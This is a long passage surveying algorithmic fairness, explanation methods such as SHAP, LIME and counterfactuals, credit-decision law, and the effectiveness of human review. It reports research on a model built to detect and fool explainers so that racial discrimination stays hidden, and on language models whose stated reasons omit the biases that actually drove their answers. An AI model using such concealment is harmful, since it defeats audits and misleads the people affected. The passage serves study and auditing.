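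In the actuarial view, a price is fair if it matches the expected cost. *A Foundational Study of Algorithmic Bias* (Ruzicka, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), from the American Academy of Actuaries, explains that state insurance regulators call a price difference unfair if sound actuarial principles and past losses do not justify it. An insurers' association has argued that disparate impact conflicts with this standard, since a neutral pricing system can burden one group more and still charge everyone according to risk. If the insurer ignored the score in the left-hand column, high-score customers would pay more than they cost, and a competitor could win them with a lower price.

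The civil-rights position is that a company should have to show both that its model predicts losses and that no other variable, such as miles driven, would predict claims as well with a smaller gap between groups. Even in the left-hand column, group B pays $80 more per person on average, perhaps because its members have had less access to credit. Applicants in Texas and Florida alleged that the insurer Allstate's credit scoring had a disparate impact on minorities by making their premiums unfairly high. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reports that the case ended in a settlement.

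The two positions should agree about the right-hand column, where the score adds no information once the group is known. An insurer can check for this by comparing claims within each group, but it needs data on group membership. Few insurers seem likely to check voluntarily, and one specialist told Black, Bogen and colleagues that insurers would test for bias only if required to. A national council of state legislators defines proxy discrimination as intentional, although Ruzicka and colleagues note that algorithms can produce it without anyone intending to. The two positions still disagree about the left-hand column, because they differ on who should bear the cost of a real difference in risk.

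### Whether the correction is itself discrimination

Reducing a disparity usually requires data on race or sex, so a company that does so may face a claim of disparate treatment. The risk depends on how the company uses the data, though many lenders believe they can't use it at any point in building a model. Setting a separate threshold for each racial group changes a person's result because of that person's race. Reweighting uses race in training, but the finished model doesn't need it as an input. A company can also search for a less discriminatory model by training several without data on race and using that data only to compare their results. Lawyers at one lender accepted this kind of search. Another lender lets modellers test for bias but limits the number of runs, because someone who ran 150 versions could work out much of the data on race that is hidden from them.

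Black, Raghavan and Barocas report a reply by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to have a company use one model instead of another that is equally accurate. In her view, someone rejected under the chosen model therefore can't claim to have lost a loan or job that was rightfully theirs, since there was never a single correct model for the company to depart from.

This is a good answer to an individual who objects to the choice between two new models. It is weaker when a company replaces a model already in use, because people whom the old model would have approved can point to it as a baseline. It also doesn't satisfy critics who object to any decision made with race in mind, even if the model applies the same rule to every applicant. Chien and colleagues trace that dispute to two views of discrimination law. One holds that the law forbids classifying people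 by race at all, and the other that it exists to break down hierarchies between groups, which may require taking race into account.

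## Explaining the model and its decisions

A lender that has found a fairer model still has to explain its decisions. Suppose it refuses an applicant whose score is 0.23, just above its threshold of 0.20. Three people may want to know why. The developer who maintains the model needs to know how it behaves over thousands of cases to find faults, such as an input that acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The loan officer needs to know what the model uses and what it ignores to decide whether to rely on this score. The applicant wants to know whether the lender's facts are right, whether they have grounds to challenge the decision, and what would get them approved next time.

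The lender can use a model that all three can read, or keep an opaque model and use another program to explain its results afterwards.

### Models that people can read

Readable models include points scorecards, short lists of rules, small decision trees and additive models such as Amsterdam's Smart Check. A computer can learn any of these from data. One way, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes, is to search for the model that minimises

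share of past cases misclassified + λ × size of the model,

where the size might be the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

From the Florida data that ProPublica used to study COMPAS, such a program produced this complete model:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
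- Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Another program produced a five-line scorecard for the risk of arrest within three years of release. Someone released at 22 whose only earlier arrest was for burglary scores 1 point, a risk of 50%. Someone released at 45 with the same record scores −1, a risk of 11.9%.

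Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models like these. An explanation computed afterwards can't match an opaque model everywhere, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten. Even an explanation that predicts the same results may give the wrong reasons. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a program could "explain" many COMPAS scores by race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to the scores. (ProPublica's counts of false positives and false negatives don't depend on that formula.)

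A readable model also helps officials combine its output with other information. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who could read the model would know to consider the charge separately. Short models leave less room for clerical mistakes, too. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate when the data is structured and the inputs are meaningful, such as age and number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The team could interpret the results, which let them find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions much more than changing methods did. Rudin's claim is harder to defend for long sequences of raw data, such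 as the customer transactions used to train Nubank's neural network.

Rudin proposes forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker version seems the better place to start, because regulators could then see how much accuracy, if any, the opaque model adds before deciding whether to allow it.

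Readable models can still discriminate. The rule list above predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no record, but not for a woman of the same age with no record. Anyone can see that rule and object to it, but discrimination by proxy is harder to see. The Dutch student grants agency's formula was simple enough to work out by hand, yet it tracked students' migration background. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) cites legal research that makes the same point about correlated variables in fully transparent models. To find this kind of discrimination, someone has to count the results for each group.

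### Shapley values

The most common explanations of opaque models are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its contribution to the score. Many, including those from the popular program SHAP, are based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

Suppose a model predicts default from income and postcode alone. Its average score is 0.30, but one applicant scores 0.80. To measure the effect of income alone, the program keeps this applicant's income, fills in postcodes from other applicants, and averages the resulting scores. This gives 0.40. Keeping the postcode and filling in other applicants' incomes gives 0.50.

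The amount each input adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

| | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Postcode first | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.20** | **0.30** |

The two values add up to 0.50, the difference between the applicant's score and the average. Alone, income would have added only 0.10 and postcode only 0.20. The remaining 0.20 comes from their combination, and the method splits it equally between them. A model that counts a low income more heavily in some postcodes than in others could produce these figures, but the applicant could not tell from the two values that the combination mattered.

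Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample of those orders. Filling in other people's data can also create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

Swapping in other applicants' incomes lowers the score by 0.30 on average, from 0.80 to 0.50, and a particular pay rise might not lower it at all. The 0.20 is therefore not the amount by which a better income would lower the score, though an applicant might read it that way.

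### Local surrogate models

A local surrogate is a simple formula that imitates an opaque model for cases similar to one person's. A program called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the person's record, has the model score them, and fits a formula to the scores. It chooses the formula that minimises

Σ closeness × (model's score − formula's score)² + a penalty for complexity,

so it tries hardest to match the copies most like the original. The general-purpose version of SHAP works in a similar way, but weights the copies so that the formula yields Shapley values.

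Suppose the applicant who scored 0.23 earns €30,000. The model gives the same score for any income from €26,000 up to €32,000, where the score drops to 0.15. A program tries five incomes, counts them equally and fits a straight line:

| Income | €26,000 | €28,000 | €30,000 | €32,000 | €34,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model's score** | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Line's score** | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.198 | 0.174 | 0.150 |

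On the line, each extra €1,000 lowers the score by 0.012, although the model's score doesn't change between €30,000 and €31,000. The applicant's score on the line is 0.198, which is below the threshold, so an applicant whom the model refuses would be approved. If the program had tried only incomes within €1,000 of the applicant's, the line would have been flat, and the explanation would have been that income doesn't matter. Neither result is a programming error. The user has to choose how far from the applicant's income to look, and the right distance depends on the question the user wants to answer.

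### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result: "Had your income been €32,000, you would have got the loan." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) discuss how such statements can help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

To produce a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the application that would bring the score down to the threshold. This requires comparing changes of different kinds. Suppose an applicant would be approved with either €2,000 more income or €3,000 less debt. If incomes typically vary by €10,000 between applicants and debts by €5,000, the income change counts as 0.2 and the debt change as 0.6, so the program recommends the higher income. But this applicant may have €3,000 in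 savings and no prospect of a pay rise. Rudin objects to counterfactuals partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person. A lender can reduce the problem by offering several counterfactuals.

A lender can easily check a counterfactual by running the altered application through the model, but the counterfactual can still be bad advice. Nobody can act on "had you been ten years older". A program can leave out inputs that people can't change, but it may then find nothing to recommend, and the lender should admit that. Acting on the advice can also change other inputs. If the applicant takes a new job that pays €32,000, their time in the job drops from six years to zero, and the model may reject the application again. The lender may also have retrained the model in the meantime, and an equally accurate version might require €35,000. The lender could make the advice dependable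 by promising to honour it for a fixed period.

A single counterfactual doesn't reveal discrimination either. A woman who learns that she needed €32,000 can't tell whether a man with the same record would have needed only €28,000. The developer can find out by running both applications.

### What feature attributions can't establish

Suppose three lenders each use a model whose only input is income. A third of applicants earn €20,000, a third €30,000 and a third €40,000.

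| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| €30,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| €40,000 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

When a model has only one input, the Shapley value is the applicant's score minus the average score. For an applicant who earns €30,000, this value is zero in all three models. Yet a higher income would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B and make no difference under model C.

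Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. If a type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, any attribution could come from models that respond in opposite ways to small changes in the person's inputs. Someone who has only the attribution therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether raising an input would raise the score, or whether the input affects the score at all. The result covers SHAP and other methods that treat inputs separately when the model does and whose numbers add up to the difference between the person's score and the average. It doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour these methods recover exactly.

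Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets to test how often the problem their theorem shows is possible occurs in practice. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but nobody could have predicted when. The networks were small and the datasets were standard research ones, so the size of the problem in a real bank's model remains uncertain.

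The proposed remedy is to change the input many times and rerun the model. For fairly smooth models, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether changing ten inputs by 5% moves the score by more than 1%. Such a test would detect over 90% of real effects without false alarms. This is feasible for developers of most models used in lending or welfare, but applicants can't do it without access to the model.

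*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. Suppose applicants with higher incomes also pay higher rents. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on income, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies mainly on rent. A faithful ranking would put income first for one model and rent first for the other, so an applicant could receive a different main reason after a routine retraining. Treating income and rent as tied could keep the ranking stable, but would leave it incomplete.

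Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods, and 21 had often encountered these conflicts. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. In a separate study, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

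Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement partly by the overlap between two explanation methods' lists of the most important inputs. If two lists of five have three inputs in common, the agreement is 60%. A developer can calculate this before relying on either list. Without this check, a vendor could try several methods and publish whichever list contains the fewest obvious proxies.

### Models built to fool an explainer

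Slack and colleagues showed that someone could hide even blatant discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Both programs explain a model by having it score altered records, which often look unlike real ones. The researchers therefore trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a model that relied on it. When the detector judged a record real, the model used only race, predicting high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. When the record seemed artificial, the model used an irrelevant decoy input.

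On the COMPAS data, LIME ranked the decoy as the most important input for every defendant in the test. With SHAP, the trick kept race from ranking first for 84% of defendants. The deception was less complete with SHAP because the detector sometimes misclassified real records, and the model matched the purely racist one on only 91% of them. With gender as the hidden input in German credit data, the trick worked against LIME for 91% of people and against SHAP for 85%. *SHLIME* (2025) is one later attempt to defend against such attacks.

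This model was designed to discriminate, and nobody would build one like it by accident. But the experiment shows why a vendor's innocent-looking explanation is weak evidence that a model is fair. Counting the model's results for real defendants would reveal the discrimination immediately, because the model can only discriminate by treating real people differently. An auditor who tests only invented cases may miss it for the same reason LIME did.

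### Whether explanations help people find bad results

Even an accurate explanation may not help people notice discrimination. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model trained to be biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Each participant judged ten applicants, learned that the model was biased, then judged ten more. In each set of ten, the model predicted that two of the five women and three of the five men would repay on time.

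Explanations that showed gender counting against women helped participants see that the model was unfair, but explanations that showed a university counting against its graduates did not. In both cases, participants who saw explanations approved fewer women than those who saw only the prediction. They may have found it easier to rationalise a biased result when it came with reasons. The model was simple and the explanations described it accurately, so a more faithful explanation method would not have solved the problem.

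Telling participants about the bias did not significantly change their decisions unless they also had explanations. When the bias came through the university, being told about it and given explanations led them to approve women and men at more equal rates. An official may therefore need to know both that the model is biased and which inputs carry the bias.

More information can also make people less critical. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) tested a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The experiment randomly assigned 83 people to see different amounts of information about the model. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and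 who had built the model. Another also saw the model's accuracy, and a third also saw charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates. The information was true but didn't reveal the model's rule.

The people who saw the most agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. In written comments, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least raised a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule, which would have been hard to spot from the eight candidates each person judged, but an official who sees a few cases a day has the same difficulty.

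Readable models have been disappointing in such experiments too. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes experiments with 3,800 people, only some of whom could see how a model worked. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict. But seeing inside the model made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This weakens Rudin's case for giving readable models to officials, but not the case for giving them to developers, who have time to study the whole model.

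Medical studies also found no clear gain in accuracy from adding explanations to AI advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI advice raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%, and explanations brought no significant further gain. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it, though the last difference could be due to chance.

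A more promising approach is to show officials a measure of the bias itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 48 people without legal training make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. With the chart, their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. However, the chart improved fairness only marginally over the advice without it. The advice was also balanced between groups by design and the bias figures were simulated, so the study doesn't show that a chart would protect people from a biased model.

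People also disagree about what counts as a fault. In *Explaining Models* (2019), participants used different criteria to judge a model's fairness, and some trusted it simply because it used data. An organisation that wants staff to report unfair results has to tell them what it considers unfair.

### The reasons language models give

A language model's explanation of its decision is more text that the model has generated, and it may leave out whatever actually changed the answer. Because the explanation is in ordinary words, the model's decisions seem easier to check than those of a boosted-tree model.

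*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to find such omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The method tests a model on pairs of applications that differ in one detail and, where the decision changes, checks whether the model's reasoning mentions that detail. It reports a hidden bias if the detail has a statistically significant effect and the reasoning rarely mentions it. It found such biases in the hiring test. An influence doesn't count as hidden if the model gives it as a reason, as at least one model did with applicants' ability to speak Spanish.

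*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and answers of five language models. In most cases the correlation between the two was below 0.6, so bias in the reasoning accounted for less than 36% of the variation in answer bias. A model can therefore reason in neutral terms and still give a biased answer. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and a deployer would have to repeat the measurement on its own model.

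Stated reasons are still useful to someone reviewing a single decision. If a model writes that it rejected an applicant for lacking a licence, and the CV lists the licence, the reviewer has found an error. But reasons that never mention age don't show that age had no influence. The deployer needs a paired test to check whether age had an influence.

### What an explanation must contain by law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications Based on AI* (2023) explains that a lender must state the specific, principal reasons, and these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may use the reasons on the official sample form only if they meet this standard.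 Venable (2023) gives an example from the regulation: a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" is too broad. According to Mondaq, it is not enough to cite internal policies or say the applicant's score was too low. Our lender therefore can't simply tell the applicant that 0.23 is above 0.20.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* that these duties apply equally to "black-box" models, even when their complexity makes the reasons hard to identify. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to the entry in NCLC's consumer law library, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022). The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, so a lender would be unwise to treat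 complexity as an excuse. States can add their own duties, as Colorado has done with notices about automated decisions.

The American rule requires lenders to explain why they refused an application, not what the applicant should change. Shapley values are better suited to explaining the refusal than to advising the applicant, and in the two-input example a lender might list postcode and then income. But if SHAP and LIME give different principal reasons, the lender needs a better basis than habit for choosing between them. It could change each factor in turn and rerun the application.

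European law gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. According to the judgment, published by BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

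The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that a woman whose credit had been assessed automatically was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how, so that she could challenge the result. The company also had to explain why the actual result differed from the one it had given her. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. In the judgment, the court held that a detailed description of every step isn't one either, and that a model's complexity doesn't remove the duty to explain it.

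The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The court left the Austrian court to decide what was sufficient in this case. A company that tells someone only that an income of €32,000 would have changed the result takes a risk, because it hasn't disclosed what other data it used. A safer explanation would list the data, describe how the main items affected the result, and give one or more changes that would have reversed it.

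A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow this blanket exclusion.

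## Making human review effective

Many organisations have a person check a classifier's results before acting on them. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency, for instance, defended its model by pointing out that a human investigator always made the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that only 21% of companies reject job applicants without human review. Such a check improves the results only if the reviewer is more likely to overturn a wrong result than a right one.

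### How much review can change

The welfare agency in the earlier example had 1,600 justified flags and 4,900 mistaken ones. If its reviewers uphold 95% of the justified flags, the outcome depends on how many of the mistaken ones they clear.

| | Justified flags left | Mistaken flags left | Share of remaining flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No review** | 1,600 | 4,900 | 24.6% |
| **Reviewers clear 10% of mistaken flags** | 1,520 | 4,410 | 25.6% |
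| **Reviewers clear 80% of mistaken flags** | 1,520 | 980 | 60.8% |

Review multiplies the odds that a flag is justified by

share of justified flags upheld ÷ share of mistaken flags upheld.

This ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, for the weaker reviewers and 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, for the better ones. The number of flags that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of how well they review. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would overturn half of all flags, including 800 justified ones, and 24.6% of the remaining flags would be justified, the same share as before review.

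At 20 minutes each, reviewing 6,500 flags takes about 2,170 hours, more than a year's full-time work for one person. At an assumed €40 an hour, the review costs about €87,000. Using the earlier invented figures of €100 for an investigation and €500 saved for each wrong claim stopped, clearing 80 justified flags loses another €40,000. The weaker reviewers avoid 570 investigations, which saves only €57,000, so the agency loses €70,000 overall. The better ones avoid 4,000 investigations, which saves €400,000 and leaves the agency €273,000 better off. Neither group finds any of the 400 wrong claims that the model missed, because reviewers receive only flagged claims.

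### What a reviewer needs

To clear a mistaken flag, a reviewer usually needs information that the model did not have. A welfare officer might get this by phoning the claimant's employer. An officer who sees only the score and the data behind it has to predict better than the model, which the agency probably bought because it predicts better than the agency's staff.

The officer also needs time to make the call, enough competence to interpret the answer, and the authority to clear the flag. Penalties can undermine that authority. If a supervisor questions every cleared flag but never an upheld one, upholding flags is safer for the officer. Reviewers also need feedback, because someone who has cleared 50 flags without learning the outcomes can't tell whether 5 or 45 of those decisions were right.

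Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these needs. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 adds duties for the deployer.

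| Reviewer's need | What the two articles require |
|---|---|
| Independent information | No specific requirement |
| Time | No specific requirement, though the deployer must give "necessary support" |
| Competence | The provider must enable reviewers to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output. The deployer must choose people with the necessary competence and training. |
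| Authority | Reviewers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it. The deployer must give them the necessary authority. |
| Freedom from penalty for disagreeing | No specific requirement |
| Feedback on past decisions | No specific requirement |

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. For systems that identify people from biometric data such as facial images, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. In other cases the article doesn't require a person to check every result, and it sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

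Making reviewers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. They both acted on wrong advice and failed to act when the system gave no alert.

### Experiments with biased advice

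Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people in the United States to choose job candidates. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs, then picked three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so anyone who picked three of them had to pick more from one group than the other. Participants first chose without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias towards white candidates was based on tests of three real language models.

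These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager:

| Advice | How often it favoured white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
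| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the advice almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. In some conditions, the advice influenced even participants who rated it as poor. Inattention can't fully explain this, because the analysis excluded the 15% of rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand seemed to make participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

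The experiment made the advice easy to follow because the four candidates were equally good, so following a recommendation never meant rejecting a better candidate. It is therefore strong evidence that biased advice decides close cases, but weaker evidence that recruiters would follow such advice when it favors a clearly weaker candidate.

Professionals followed advice much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Another 528 people played the applicants, who each added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and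 was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without advice from a model. Another third received advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

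Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher overall than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this behaviour algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. Even a weak influence can reverse a small preference. For example, if professionals would choose the woman in 52 of 100 mixed pairs and the advice changes five of those choices to the man, they choose her in 47. Most professionals would have earned more by always following either model, but they followed the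 advice so rarely that those with a model earned no more than those without one.

Reviewers can also add bias that isn't in the model's scores. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to predict defendants' risk with the help of a model's risk score. The workers predicted less accurately than the model even though they could see its predictions, and they couldn't tell how accurate they or the model were. Using the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

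This racial pattern may not hold generally. It appeared in every design that Green and Chen compared in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). But when *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) repeated one of those designs, participants' predictions were slightly higher than the model's for both groups, and the difference was larger for white defendants. Green cites more worrying evidence from real courts. In studies from several American jurisdictions, judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

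### Child welfare workers who disregarded the score

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, responded to a risk score very differently. Teams of child welfare workers there meet to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The county introduced a model that uses 460 inputs to predict whether a child will be removed from home within two years, expressed as a score from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had a less than 5% chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35% chance.

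*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings covering 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see the risk score. Those teams read the family's history and the new report, discussed the case and reached a decision before they looked at the score. The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report.

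When the score agreed with their decision, workers accepted it without question. They found scores in the middle of the range useless. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which the teams could have used to agree on a cut-off, but in the transcripts they discussed only the score.

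When a high or low score contradicted their decision, workers usually explained it away. They said the model relied too much on a family's past, gave too much weight to things like a parent's drinking, or lacked context. Some of this was correct. The model did not use the new report, so a child with a fresh injury and no history could get a very low score. But workers also wrongly assumed the model counted parents' criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

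Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team that had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a score of 20 led workers to alert the colleagues handling an open report about the same child. Scores and decisions were not significantly associated. If both had addressed the same question, they would probably have been associated even if nobody had looked at the scores, so the lack of association suggests that they addressed different questions. The model predicted removal from home within two years, while the workers were deciding whether a particular report justified an investigation.

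The study can't show whether the workers were right to disregard the scores, because it didn't track what happened to the children. It also covers only one county, soon after the model was introduced, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them.

### Why people follow some advice and disregard other advice

The timing of the advice is one likely reason for the difference. Participants in the hiring experiment saw the recommendations while they were still reading the CVs. The Douglas County teams saw the score after committing to a decision in front of colleagues, so they had a reason to defend that decision when the score contradicted it.

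The workers also had information that the model lacked, such as whether the person making the report was in a custody dispute, while the hiring participants had only four minutes and no way to check a CV. The form of the advice may also matter. A reviewer can simply follow a recommendation to interview someone, but still has to decide whether a score of 12 out of 20 is high enough.

Fear of blame can make people follow advice only when it favours intervention. Both changes in Douglas County were towards more action. In another meeting, workers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision not to investigate "because of the score". A worker who ignores a high score may be blamed if the child is later hurt, but a needless investigation rarely attracts the same attention. Green cites evidence that American judges also deviate from risk scores mostly to detain people whom the tool recommended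 releasing.

A score can also change what a reviewer cares about. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) considered whether risk scores make people give more weight to reducing risk and less to other values, such as a defendant's liberty. Green reports that experiments with judges, law students and laypeople suggest they do, and that people don't notice the change. Seeing a score could therefore make a judge harsher even if the judge disagrees with it.

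None of these studies varied all of these conditions, so nobody knows how much each one matters. A trial in Northampton County, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), fits the timing explanation. Supervisors saw a risk score alongside the usual records for a random subset of 4,752 child referrals. With the score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. But these supervisors were deciding what to do for a child, not whether to investigate as the teams were, so timing may not be the reason they used the score.

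### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green examined 41 laws, policies and other documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that they have two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't do what the documents expect of them. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system and to blame junior staff when it fails. After a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed the investigation rather than the facial recognition system, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

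Some rules are easy to evade. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might avoid the restriction by having someone approve every result. The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed this loophole in its SCHUFA ruling. Other rules contradict themselves. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it has to be good enough for that purpose.

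Green would require agencies to publish evidence that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. An agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green thinks human review cannot make a system acceptable if it is unjust even when accurate, as critics say of police facial recognition.

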